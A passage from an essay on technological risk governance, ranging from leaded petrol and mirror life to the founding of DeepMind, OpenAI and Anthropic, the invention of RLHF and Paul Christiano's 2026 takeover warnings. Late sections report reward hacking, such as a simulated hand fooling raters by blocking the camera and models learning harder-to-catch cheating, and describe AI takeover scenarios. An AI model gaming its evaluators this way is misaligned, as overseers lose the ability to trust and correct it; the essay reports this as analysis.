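The biologists probably held back more because they had little money at stake than because they were in danger themselves. Danger alone didn't stop Midgley, who poisoned himself with lead and went on promoting it. No biologist had a factory to write off or shareholders to answer to, and a scientist who dropped mirror cells could move to a related project. The two groups of biologists made different choices partly because the technologies differed in value. Recombinant DNA promised new medicines and its risks looked containable, so scientists kept it and added safeguards. Mirror bacteria promised little that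 chemistry couldn't provide, so scientists had less reason to pursue them.

It is also easier to reach everyone in a small field, but a voluntary pause works only if they all keep to it. Influenza researchers stopped some of their most controversial experiments in January 2012 and resumed them a year later. In 2015 an international summit declared it irresponsible to make gene-edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions, but three years later He Jiankui made them in China. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, told Zadeh that funders and publishers are the "real levers of scientific careers" and should enforce the limits on mirror life. That would deter scientists who want grants and publications, but not one who has a private backer and does not want to publish.

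## What studies of many technologies find

Biologists may have been willing to hold back partly because stopping an experiment is easier than withdrawing a product already on sale. Edward Parson, an environmental law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, makes a broader version of this argument in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. He thinks the dilemma of control is real but much worse for some kinds of risk than for others. To control a risk, a society must know what causes it and have the power to act, though more knowledge can partly make up for less power, and vice versa.

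### Which risks are easier to manage

Parson looked back over about forty years of mainly environmental, health and safety risks. He described three kinds that rich democracies had managed fairly well and three that they had found harder to manage.

| Kind of risk | Example | Early knowledge of the risk | Power to control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Managed well** | | | |
| Familiar harm from a new technology | Air pollution from burning fuel | Good | Fair, after a delay |
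| Rare disaster in a system with built-in precautions | Nuclear power, airliners | Limited | Strong |
| Danger from research itself | Recombinant DNA | Very limited | Very strong |
| **Managed badly** | | | |
| Newly discovered way of causing harm | CFCs and ozone | Poor | Weak, because the product is already in wide use |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones and road accidents | Poor | Weak, because rules must target behaviour |
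| Harm from a loosely defined group of technologies | Nanotechnology | Very poor | Weak, because rules may miss their target |

Chemists already know what a new engine's exhaust does, even if the engine works in an unfamiliar way. Campaigners for cleaner air often lose their first one or two disputes with industry, then win as the pollution grows and the equipment to reduce it improves. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation can't predict every way a complicated system might fail, so they add several layers of protection. Research is even easier to control, because public funders can attach conditions to their grants and the scientists mostly know one another.

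Some physics experiments, like recombinant DNA research, raised fears of a catastrophe. A few experts thought that colliding heavy nuclei in new particle accelerators on Long Island and near Geneva might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Physicists assessed the danger, most were satisfied, and the experiments went ahead. Parson counts this as a success but concedes that humanity may simply have been lucky.

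CFCs were harder to deal with because companies had been selling them for decades before Molina and Rowland worked out how they destroy ozone. Scientists have sincere doubts about any such discovery when it is new, and manufacturers raise more doubts out of self-interest. Where the harm depends on how people respond, their behaviour can partly offset an improvement. Cars that use less fuel are cheaper to drive, so people drive further, which can cancel up to a third of the fuel saving.

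Parson classes AI as a loosely defined technology, along with nanotechnology, synthetic biology and climate engineering. Each name covers many activities with different risks, so a law against "AI" could ban harmless programs and miss dangerous ones. He also expected advances in AI to create more risks that depend on how people and governments respond. He wrote in about 2016, before a handful of companies came to dominate the training of the most capable models. This concentration makes developers easier to find than his description suggests, although their users are as scattered as he expected.

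Leaded petrol does not fit this scheme easily. Lead was one of the oldest known poisons, so the fuel looks like a familiar harm from a new technology, yet American regulators took almost fifty years to start removing it. Parson could answer that the damage from small doses was a new discovery, which would put the fuel among the risks that societies manage badly. But if a case can be reclassified once its outcome is known, the scheme explains the past better than it predicts the future. Parson acknowledges that the kinds overlap and leave some cases out. He finds that climate change does not quite fit, because scientists had understood its basic cause for over a century.

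For the harder risks, Parson advises acting earlier and on weaker evidence. He wants risk researchers to speculate in a disciplined way about how people might want to use a new capability, and governments to be more willing to restrict it, even at the research stage. Governments would then loosen or tighten the restrictions as they learned more. He admits that this would move some power from elected politicians to technical experts.

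### Thirty-four histories of warnings

Parson picked examples to illustrate an argument. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) has longer case studies by many authors, who all worked from the same questions. It added 20 cases to the 14 in a 2001 volume of the same name. The subjects include asbestos, overfishing, leaded petrol and mobile phones.

Governments took precautions in only five of the 34 cases, including the European ban on hormones in cattle feed, according to *More or less precaution?*, a European Environment Agency chapter by David Gee, who started the project. In most of the others, warnings came long before anyone acted on them. The agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which closes the 2001 volume, puts the usual gap at many years or decades, and at over a century in some cases. It gives no average, and the gaps vary so widely that an average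 would mean little.

| Hazard | Early warning | Action | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | Full ban, 1999 | 101 |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | 1925 | Order to reduce lead, 1973 | 48 |
| Antibiotics to fatten livestock in Europe | 1960s | First wide bans, 1990s | About 30 |
| CFCs | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |
| Mercury in Minamata Bay, Japan | 1956 | Factory stopped the process responsible, 1968 | 12 |

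The length of a gap depends on which warning a historian counts as the first credible one, and that choice is much easier once the warning has come true. For leaded petrol, a historian could as easily start from the private letters of 1922 as from the 1925 conference.

The European Environment Agency reports that governments sometimes acted promptly. They did so on a pregnancy drug, an ingredient of plastics and a pesticide after four to seven people had developed very rare cancers or, with the pesticide, low sperm counts. A few identifiable victims seem to have influenced governments more than years of argument about possible harm. If developers and risk researchers meet early enough, there are not yet any victims whose cases could persuade governments to act.

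The 2001 volume's most useful idea for judging early contact is its distinction between two kinds of ignorance. The European Environment Agency uses "institutional ignorance" for cases where somebody knows about a danger but the decision-makers do not, and "societal ignorance" for cases where nobody knows. Better communication can fix institutional ignorance, which the agency's editors found in most of their cases, but not societal ignorance, such as the ignorance about CFCs before 1974. The remedies for societal ignorance are research and, much as Collingridge argued, keeping several technologies in use.

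Governments have funded little of that research. The European Union spent €28.5 billion over two decades on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and about 3 per cent of it went to studying their hazards, according to the European Environment Agency.

Many of the decision-makers in these histories knew about the risks. The European Environment Agency, summarising a chapter on business, notes that in virtually every case companies believed it was profitable to carry on. The exceptions were mostly firms that bought a hazardous product and could switch to an alternative. Johnson & Johnson, for example, stopped using CFCs in its spray cans in 1977, ten years before the Montreal Protocol.

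The agency's editors and advisers mostly chose cases of ignored warnings, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often developers ignore warnings. Suppose risk researchers give developers 1,000 warnings, 100 of them correct, and developers heed half of the correct warnings and half of the incorrect ones. A book about the resulting harm would contain only the 50 correct warnings that developers ignored.

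The editors also looked for authors who had already studied a hazard at length, and some had taken part in the dispute over it. Herbert Needleman, who measured the lead in schoolchildren's teeth, co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol. Such authors know the evidence well but are unlikely to conclude that the original alarm was exaggerated.

### Counting the false alarms

While preparing the 2001 volume, the agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases themselves. They read the critics of regulation, interviewed experts and compiled 88 alleged false alarms, then compared each one with current scientific reviews, starting with those of international bodies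 such as the World Health Organization.

They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken measures against the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk was not real. Four of the 88 qualified:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return in force.
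- In 1976 the US government began vaccinating the whole population against swine flu.
- From 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
- American regulators were slow to allow food producers to kill germs with radiation.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. For instance, a federal research programme found that acid rain had damaged American spruce and fir forests high in the mountains, though some critics had called it harmless to the country's forests. In another third, the evidence was still too uncertain to show whether the risk was real. Hansen and Tickner excluded the rest for other reasons, chiefly that no government had acted, that the critics had considered only part of the risk, or that the precaution had created a new danger.

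A hostile opinion piece published by Cambridge Network objects that very few cases can meet this definition. The objection has some merit. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism frightened British parents into refusing the vaccine, but the case is not among the four because no government restricted the vaccine. The long halt in American orders for nuclear plants is not among them either, although coal plants, which kill far more people, kept running. Mobile phones were among the undecided cases in 2013. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between phones and brain cancer.

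Four out of 88 is therefore not the rate at which warnings prove false. Without the undecided cases and those excluded for other reasons, about 29 real risks and four false alarms remain, or one false alarm in eight. Even that figure comes from a list of the critics' favourite examples, mostly taken from a few books, and Hansen and Tickner say other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their review provides little evidence about warnings in general, but it is strong evidence against the critics who compiled those books, because so many of the examples those critics picked to prove their point turned out to be real dangers.

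A fairer test would start with the warnings rather than the disasters or the complaints. Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a plan to do this with more than 40 public warnings from 1947 to 1973. Researchers would judge, decades later, which warnings had been valid, then look for features that could have distinguished the valid ones at the time.

Swine flu is the most instructive of the false alarms because the experts had all the access to decision-makers they could want. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, and one died after a forced march. Their virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Within months President Ford had committed $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine, which gave some of them a nerve disorder that can paralyse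 or kill.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time. But one member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The minutes contain no real discussion of his idea. Officials who considered it during a break thought too many people might die while the doses were being delivered. Storing the vaccine would have been easier to reverse and, in this case, better.

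The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* argues that governments should accept more false alarms, because they can lift a precaution once research has cleared a product but can't bring back an extinct species or recall a persistent chemical pollutant. This argument is persuasive when people have a substitute in the meantime, as they did for saccharin. It is less persuasive when the precaution itself can kill, or when a technology loses its engineers and investors during the delay and can't easily get them back. A mistaken warning could then help lock in a worse alternative.

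### Ten cases of oversight

*Oversight of emerging science and technology*, a 2019 study by the policy research institute RAND Europe, includes more cases in which officials or scientists got involved early. Gunashekar, Parks and colleagues wrote it for Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research. They asked experts around the world to suggest examples, searched online for others and chose ten with Wellcome. They then read the literature on each and interviewed people connected with it.

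Three of the cases are about biology: the American advisory committee on recombinant DNA, Britain's fertility regulator and an international agreement on trade in genetically modified organisms. Four others are mainly about governments or health authorities promoting high-yield crops in India, online public services in Estonia, a European standard for mobile phones and a Danish database of patient records.

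The remaining three show how much early contact can differ. When a phone company launched M-Pesa, a service for sending money by mobile phone, in 2007, Kenya's central bank worked closely with the company to help the service grow and to limit the financial risks. In 2015 Britain's financial regulator devised a scheme that lets firms test new products on a small scale without meeting all the usual rules, so that a bad product can fail while it has few customers. American security agencies spent the 1990s pressing for secret access to encrypted messages, which cryptographers, privacy campaigners and companies opposed. The two sides disagreed about whether the danger was strong encryption, as the agencies thought, or the secret access itself.

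Gunashekar and colleagues drew eight lessons from the ten cases, among them that oversight should anticipate how a technology might develop, adapt as it changes and involve the public. They acknowledge that some of the lessons conflict, since a regulator who consults everyone can't act quickly. The advice is sensible but so general that few regulators would disagree with it. The choice of cases also limits what anyone can conclude from them. Wellcome wanted ideas that would help make Britain a leader in oversight, so the study counts both growing a technology and preventing harm as successes. It also doesn't compare each case with a similar technology that developed without oversight.

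### Social scientists in the laboratory

Historians can only study contact that happened to take place, but Erik Fisher of Arizona State University came closer to an experiment by arranging the contact himself. His Socio-Technical Integration Research project sent social scientists and humanities scholars into laboratories to question researchers about their decisions as they made them. Fisher and Guston (2012) explain in *STIR* that science policies around the world were pressing laboratories to consider the wider effects of their work, in ways that might change the research.

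The project coordinated 30 of these studies in 13 countries, according to Grantome. The laboratories worked on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other new fields. Ideally, a visitor stayed for 12 weeks and used a set of questions that Fisher had developed while working in a nanotechnology laboratory. The questions cover the decision a researcher faces, the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives and the likely outcomes.

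Suppose a chemist is about to order a solvent. A visitor asks what she needs it for and why she prefers this one, and she says it is cheap and works quickly. The visitor then asks what else she could use and what would happen if she did. She may realise she has never thought about how the laboratory will dispose of the solvent, and choose a safer one. Or she may consider the question and keep her original choice.

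Fisher distinguishes three stages in this process. At first, social and ethical considerations affect a researcher's choices without her noticing. She then becomes aware of them, and finally takes them into account deliberately. *Socio-technical Integration Research*, a chapter on the method, describes it as a way to relate changes in research to changes in researchers' awareness of the context of their work.

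CSPO, the Arizona State centre that ran the project, reported "strong indications" that such collaboration was possible and useful. The centre was assessing its own project, and the design makes its conclusion difficult to check. All 30 laboratories took part in the questioning, so comparing them can't show what they would have done without it. They had also all agreed to host a visitor, which a laboratory with something to hide would be less likely to do. A stricter test would recruit willing laboratories, send visitors to a randomly chosen half, and have someone who didn't know which laboratories had visitors judge the decisions made in all of them.

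Even a clear success in such a test would support only the weak form of the claim for early contact. A chemist who changes her solvent has made her research safer without changing its purpose, and twelve weeks is too short to learn whether the change will last in factory production.

The visitors also had trouble finding a place in the laboratory. Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein, in *From Affect to Action*, write that people who do this kind of work tend to be treated either as hostile outsiders, who have little influence, or as insiders, who risk being won over by the laboratory. The three recommend paying attention to uncomfortable moments in a collaboration, because talking about the discomfort can lead to a more useful exchange.

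### The firms that nobody in the laboratory knows

The decisions that matter may also be made outside the laboratory. Rafols, van Zwanenberg and colleagues (2009) make this objection in *The missing link in nanomaterials governance*, which discusses nanomaterials, substances engineered on a scale of billionths of a metre. They value early discussion between scientists and the public but don't think it is enough to steer the technology.

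Nanomaterials are ingredients that can each have many uses. A chemist at Imperial College London who studied titanium dioxide crystals for solar cells found that his results also applied to airport security sensors and electronic displays. An early discussion with him about the social effects of his work would probably have been about solar power.

Many companies also handle the material after it leaves the laboratory. For example, a chemical company sells titanium dioxide particles to a manufacturer of self-cleaning tiles, which sells the tiles to builders. Years later, a homeowner drills into the tiles. The original chemist can't foresee or control the choices made at each stage, and any of them can become expensive to reverse. Trade secrecy adds to the problem because outsiders often can't find out which products contain which materials.

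Rafols and colleagues therefore want governments to influence customers as well as laboratories. A government that wanted nanomaterials used in solar panels could buy solar street lights, require renewable energy in new houses or help households pay for panels. Officials could do any of these without predicting which material will work best. The early electric car is further evidence that conditions outside the laboratory matter, since its makers depended on the spread of the grid.

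The nanomaterials argument rests on an analysis of one industry, and Rafols and colleagues did not test whether buying street lights would steer research better than talking to chemists. They also limit the argument by suggesting that people might be able to direct a technology deliberately if it has a clear purpose and only a few companies make it, as with fuel cells. Leaded petrol met both conditions in 1922, but its three developers went ahead after hearing the warnings.

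## Risk researchers and the first AGI companies, 2010 to 2022

Several of the people who worried most about AI founded the leading AI companies or gave them their first money, whereas the companies behind leaded petrol heard about its dangers from outsiders. They were concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In 2010 most computer scientists thought AGI was too remote to discuss. The few people who wanted to build it went to the same conferences as the few who feared it, and some people belonged to both groups.

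### DeepMind and its first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in a 2011 interview he ranked AI as the century's greatest risk.

DeepMind was hard to finance because it had no product and hoped to build AGI. One place to look for investors was the yearly conference of the Singularity Institute, a small Californian organisation. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, but some years later it turned to studying the dangers. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the conference in August 2010 and met Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a donor to the institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gave money to research on AI risk, also invested early. So did Elon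 Musk, who had heard about the dangers of AI from Hassabis. Musk later said he had invested to keep an eye on the field, not to make a profit.

Small shareholders can watch a company but can't stop its founders from selling it. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board for the technology, as the founders had asked. Google never published the members' names. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. The early contact had led to a promise about who would control AGI, but nobody outside Google could check whether the company kept it.

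### Puerto Rico and the founding of OpenAI

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity that Tallinn had co-founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, hosted about 80 people at a conference in Puerto Rico. They included academic computer scientists, people from AI companies and risk researchers. An open letter from the meeting called for research on making AI beneficial as well as more capable, and said that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". DeepMind's three founders signed it, along with thousands of others. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams.

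The letter asked for more safety research but did not ask anyone to stop or slow down, which made it easy for developers to sign. The letter also helped make AI risk a respectable subject for computer scientists.

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he emailed Musk. In the email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman said he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a project that would belong to the world through a non-profit but pay its staff like a start-up. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

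In a longer plan that June, Altman wrote that the mission would be "to create the first general AI", according to The Tech Emails Files. He also wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement". The Decoder reports that he proposed a small elite team under five leaders, including himself and Musk, and that Musk agreed to everything.

OpenAI was announced in December 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to make money for investors. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* infers that DeepMind's success was probably one of the main reasons for founding it. The emails support this directly. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk complaining in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In 2017 his co-founders Greg Brockman and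 Ilya Sutskever told him they shared his fear of an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, but didn't want to make him a dictator either.

The Puerto Rico conference's role is harder to judge. It took place a few months before Altman's first email and drew Musk further into the subject, but both men's emails can be explained without it, since both already feared AI and Google.

Altman argued that if nobody can stop AGI, the best a worried person can do is build it more carefully than others would. Many safety-minded developers have since made the same argument. But each new company that acts on it adds a competitor and makes AGI more likely to arrive soon. Like the buyers Arthur described, developers who expected AGI may have helped bring it about.

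### Money, principles and a second departure

OpenAI, Altman's non-profit, soon ran short of funds. It says it raised less than $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). Musk told his colleagues that the project needed billions of dollars a year. He left the board in 2018, and in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

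One of the donors was Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later funded the warning about mirror life. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation expected to do more good through this partnership than through the money. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Nobody has shown that these ties biased the foundation's judgement, but a foundation in that position would have found it awkward to conclude that OpenAI should not exist.

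In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The participants drew up a list of 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90 per cent of them supported. One was that teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", and another was that AI that improves itself should be subject to strict controls. Hassabis and Sutskever were among the signers. No one was responsible for enforcing the principles, and they did not cover what a company should do if a rival ignored them.

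In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI had not used this clause by the end of 2022.

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues, including his sister. They founded Anthropic in 2021 to study the safety of large AI models by building them. He has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision for a company, and better to carry out your own. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million, eleven years after DeepMind's founding.

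### Safety teams, and a race

By 2022 the founders of three of the leading AI companies talked openly about the risk of catastrophe, and all three companies employed people to work on it. Few other industries have done anything similar. General Motors, for example, never had a laboratory of toxicologists publishing papers on how leaded petrol might poison the public.

There is also some evidence that early contact changed decisions. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude the following March, after holding it back for about a year, and explained that the gap between its model and those already public had narrowed.

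The same contacts also helped to create rival AGI companies. DeepMind got its first large investment through a conference about the dangers of AI. Fear of DeepMind led to OpenAI, and disagreement within OpenAI led to Anthropic. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for many years, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had reason to enjoy saying this about a critic, but he was also in a good position to know why he had started OpenAI.

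We can only infer how much this contact sped up AI development. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that neural networks, programs that learn from examples, could recognise objects in photographs far better than older methods. Google and Facebook soon hired leading researchers in the field for commercial reasons unrelated to AI risk, so large AI laboratories would have existed even without the investors and founders who worried about that risk. But fewer laboratories would probably have made AGI their stated aim so early, and Google might have faced less pressure to release the AI it had developed.

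### Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip

Christiano's best-known work at OpenAI is a useful test of both readings, because he did it for safety reasons and it became part of a very successful product. He joined after finishing his doctorate in 2017 and later ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

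Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that measures how well it did, and adjusts itself to get a higher reward. Someone has to write the rule that sets the reward, which is easy for a video game with a score but very hard for a task such as scrambling an egg. If the rule is slightly wrong, the program may get a high reward by doing something nobody wanted.

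Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the written rule with human judgement. Three of the six authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, including Legg. Their method, which became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), repeats four steps:

1. A program tries things out in a simulation, and the software selects pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
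2. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each moment of behaviour a reward.
4. The first program trains to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can, which produces new behaviour for people to compare.

The reward model adds up the predicted reward over each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the probability that a person prefers the first clip is:

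P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Suppose the first clip totals 2 and the second totals 1. Since e is about 2.718, e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72, so the probability that the person picks the first clip is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 per cent. Only the difference matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would give the same answer. If the person picks the second clip instead, the software adjusts the reward model to narrow or reverse the gap. Chess ratings work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

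People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time. That lowers the prediction from 73 per cent to 71 and caps it at 95 per cent, however large the gap.

The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and flip again, without having to define a backflip mathematically. This took 900 comparisons, which they made in less than an hour. On eight standard robot tasks, a program trained on 700 human comparisons came close to one trained on the true reward. Video games were harder. In one, the program failed to get past the first level even with 5,500 comparisons. About 5,000 comparisons took five hours of labour, which would cost only $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

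The experiments also showed that the method sometimes taught programs the wrong behavior. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, a program playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to very long rallies. In another experiment, which OpenAI described on its website, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, and the people comparing the clips rewarded it because it appeared to be holding the object.

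### From clips to chatbots

Christiano wanted to apply the method to language models, programs that predict the next words of a text. He expected a first version in 2018, but OpenAI finished it in 2019. His team then improved the method by applying it to summaries of articles and online posts, and other colleagues turned it into a product.

The language models of the time were poor at following instructions. When OpenAI asked GPT-3, its largest model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the model replied with a list of similar requests, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old, which plausibly continued the text but was useless as an answer.

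OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT described the remedy. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which scored answers, and then trained the language model to produce answers that scored highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to the original 85 per cent of the time.

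The small model was better than GPT-3 at doing what people asked, but it did not contain more knowledge, and OpenAI had hired and instructed the contractors who judged it. The result was still commercially important because a company could make its product much more useful for very little money. The extra training of the largest model used less than 2 per cent of the computing that had gone into GPT-3.

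OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had about 100 million monthly users by January. Google and Microsoft hurried to release their own chatbots. RLHF made models less likely to insult or mislead people, which made them easier to sell to the public, much as the containment building had made reactors both safer and easier to build near cities.

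In December 2022 Anthropic published a method in which an AI model, following written principles, does much of the comparing that people had done. From 2024 developers also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with tasks that a computer can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass a test. Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. Christiano told reporters in October 2026 that RLHF was "extremely difficult to scale" and would probably break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

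### Did the work help?

*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), published two months after ChatGPT's release, defended Christiano's decision to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He had never thought the method would be enough for very capable AI, because people would struggle to judge the consequences of such systems' actions, and a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, and they had little interest in how it might fail until someone showed it could work.

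He also argued that researchers learn more from building a simple solution and watching it go wrong than from predicting its faults. Several proposals more ambitious than the simple solution need the same parts. In one of them, called debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and they too must learn from the judge's verdicts.

The main objection was that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, which brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that imitating good examples worked almost as well, and that developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the top 100 people speeding up AI, though not the top ten, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

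Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared, disagreed with the post in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano at first found that figure unreasonable. Habryka then clarified that he was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent on that basis, but the two still drew different conclusions from it.

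| Cause | How much sooner powerful AI arrives | Whose guess |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, 2017 to 2020 | A few days | Christiano |
| A 2 to 5% rise in AI investment | 1 to 2 weeks | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | Habryka |

Habryka's guess is higher partly because he thought the new money would go to companies aiming at AGI, where each dollar would speed up progress more. He also worried that Microsoft and Google were now racing each other and would make regulation harder, which an estimate in weeks doesn't capture. Both men admitted that all four figures are guesses.

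They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the free and simple chat window, and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-3.5 that allow a rough comparison, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen tests in which the RLHF version was better by a real but modest amount, though other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might have changed more than the training method. The InstructGPT paper is better evidence because it compared models of the same size, and people preferred the ones trained with RLHF to the ones that had only imitated examples. So RLHF did improve the product, but nobody has measured how many people who used ChatGPT would not have used it without RLHF.

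Habryka doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon. He said no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own system for it, apart from Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind, which had published Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human preferences, in September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Sparrow, had led the language work at OpenAI before Christiano took it over. All three companies had learned the method from the same small group of people. One would expect this if the group had made a real difference, although a useful technique might have spread from somewhere else a year or two later.

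Another commenter argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if other people would have invented RLHF anyway, and that he was to blame for the acceleration if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research only makes things happen sooner, and that this can matter a lot. He is right, but he can't then count the benefit in full and dismiss the harm because it would have happened anyway. If RLHF would have arrived two years later without him, he gave safety researchers two more years to study its faults and companies two more years to profit from it.

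In the same exchange, Christiano made the more damaging concession that the best argument against people like him was that they had helped to train large language models in the first place, whatever they did about RLHF. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, two of his co-authors in 2017, were first and last author on the 2020 GPT-3 paper. But the two inventions GPT-3 was built on came from outside safety research. Google researchers working on translation designed the type of neural network it uses, and Alec Radford at OpenAI had the idea of first training such a network on large amounts of ordinary text.

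### Christiano's warning in 2026

On 9 November 2026 Christiano gave the first of three public lectures in Toronto. He opened with what he considered his most important point, that he saw a "high risk" of AI taking over by late 2029. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), an article for Forbes Australia, reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who introduced him, called RLHF a temporary "band-aid". RLHF teaches a model to earn a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people.

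Wiblin (2026) published the lectures in full in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano said that if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the American army. He hoped for much better odds because he didn't expect companies to go that fast, but he still called the risk exceptionally high.

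He stressed that any number was a personal opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A week after the first lecture he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent. The two statements may be close, since 4 per cent is nearer to 10 than to 1 as a ratio.

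His view of the speed of progress had changed more clearly. In two months he had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from one half to about two thirds, partly because he thought AI had achieved more in mathematics in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thought something similar could happen in AI research.

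The danger Christiano described in Toronto resembles the simulated hand in front of the camera. Models trained for high scores learn to cheat, and when developers penalise the cheating they catch, some models learn to cheat in ways that are harder to catch. Christiano had expected such problems from simple versions of RLHF since 2015, so the warning does not mean he has changed his mind about the method, but it does weaken one of his reasons for inventing it. He had hoped a working first version would lead researchers to better ones, but nine years later he told Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

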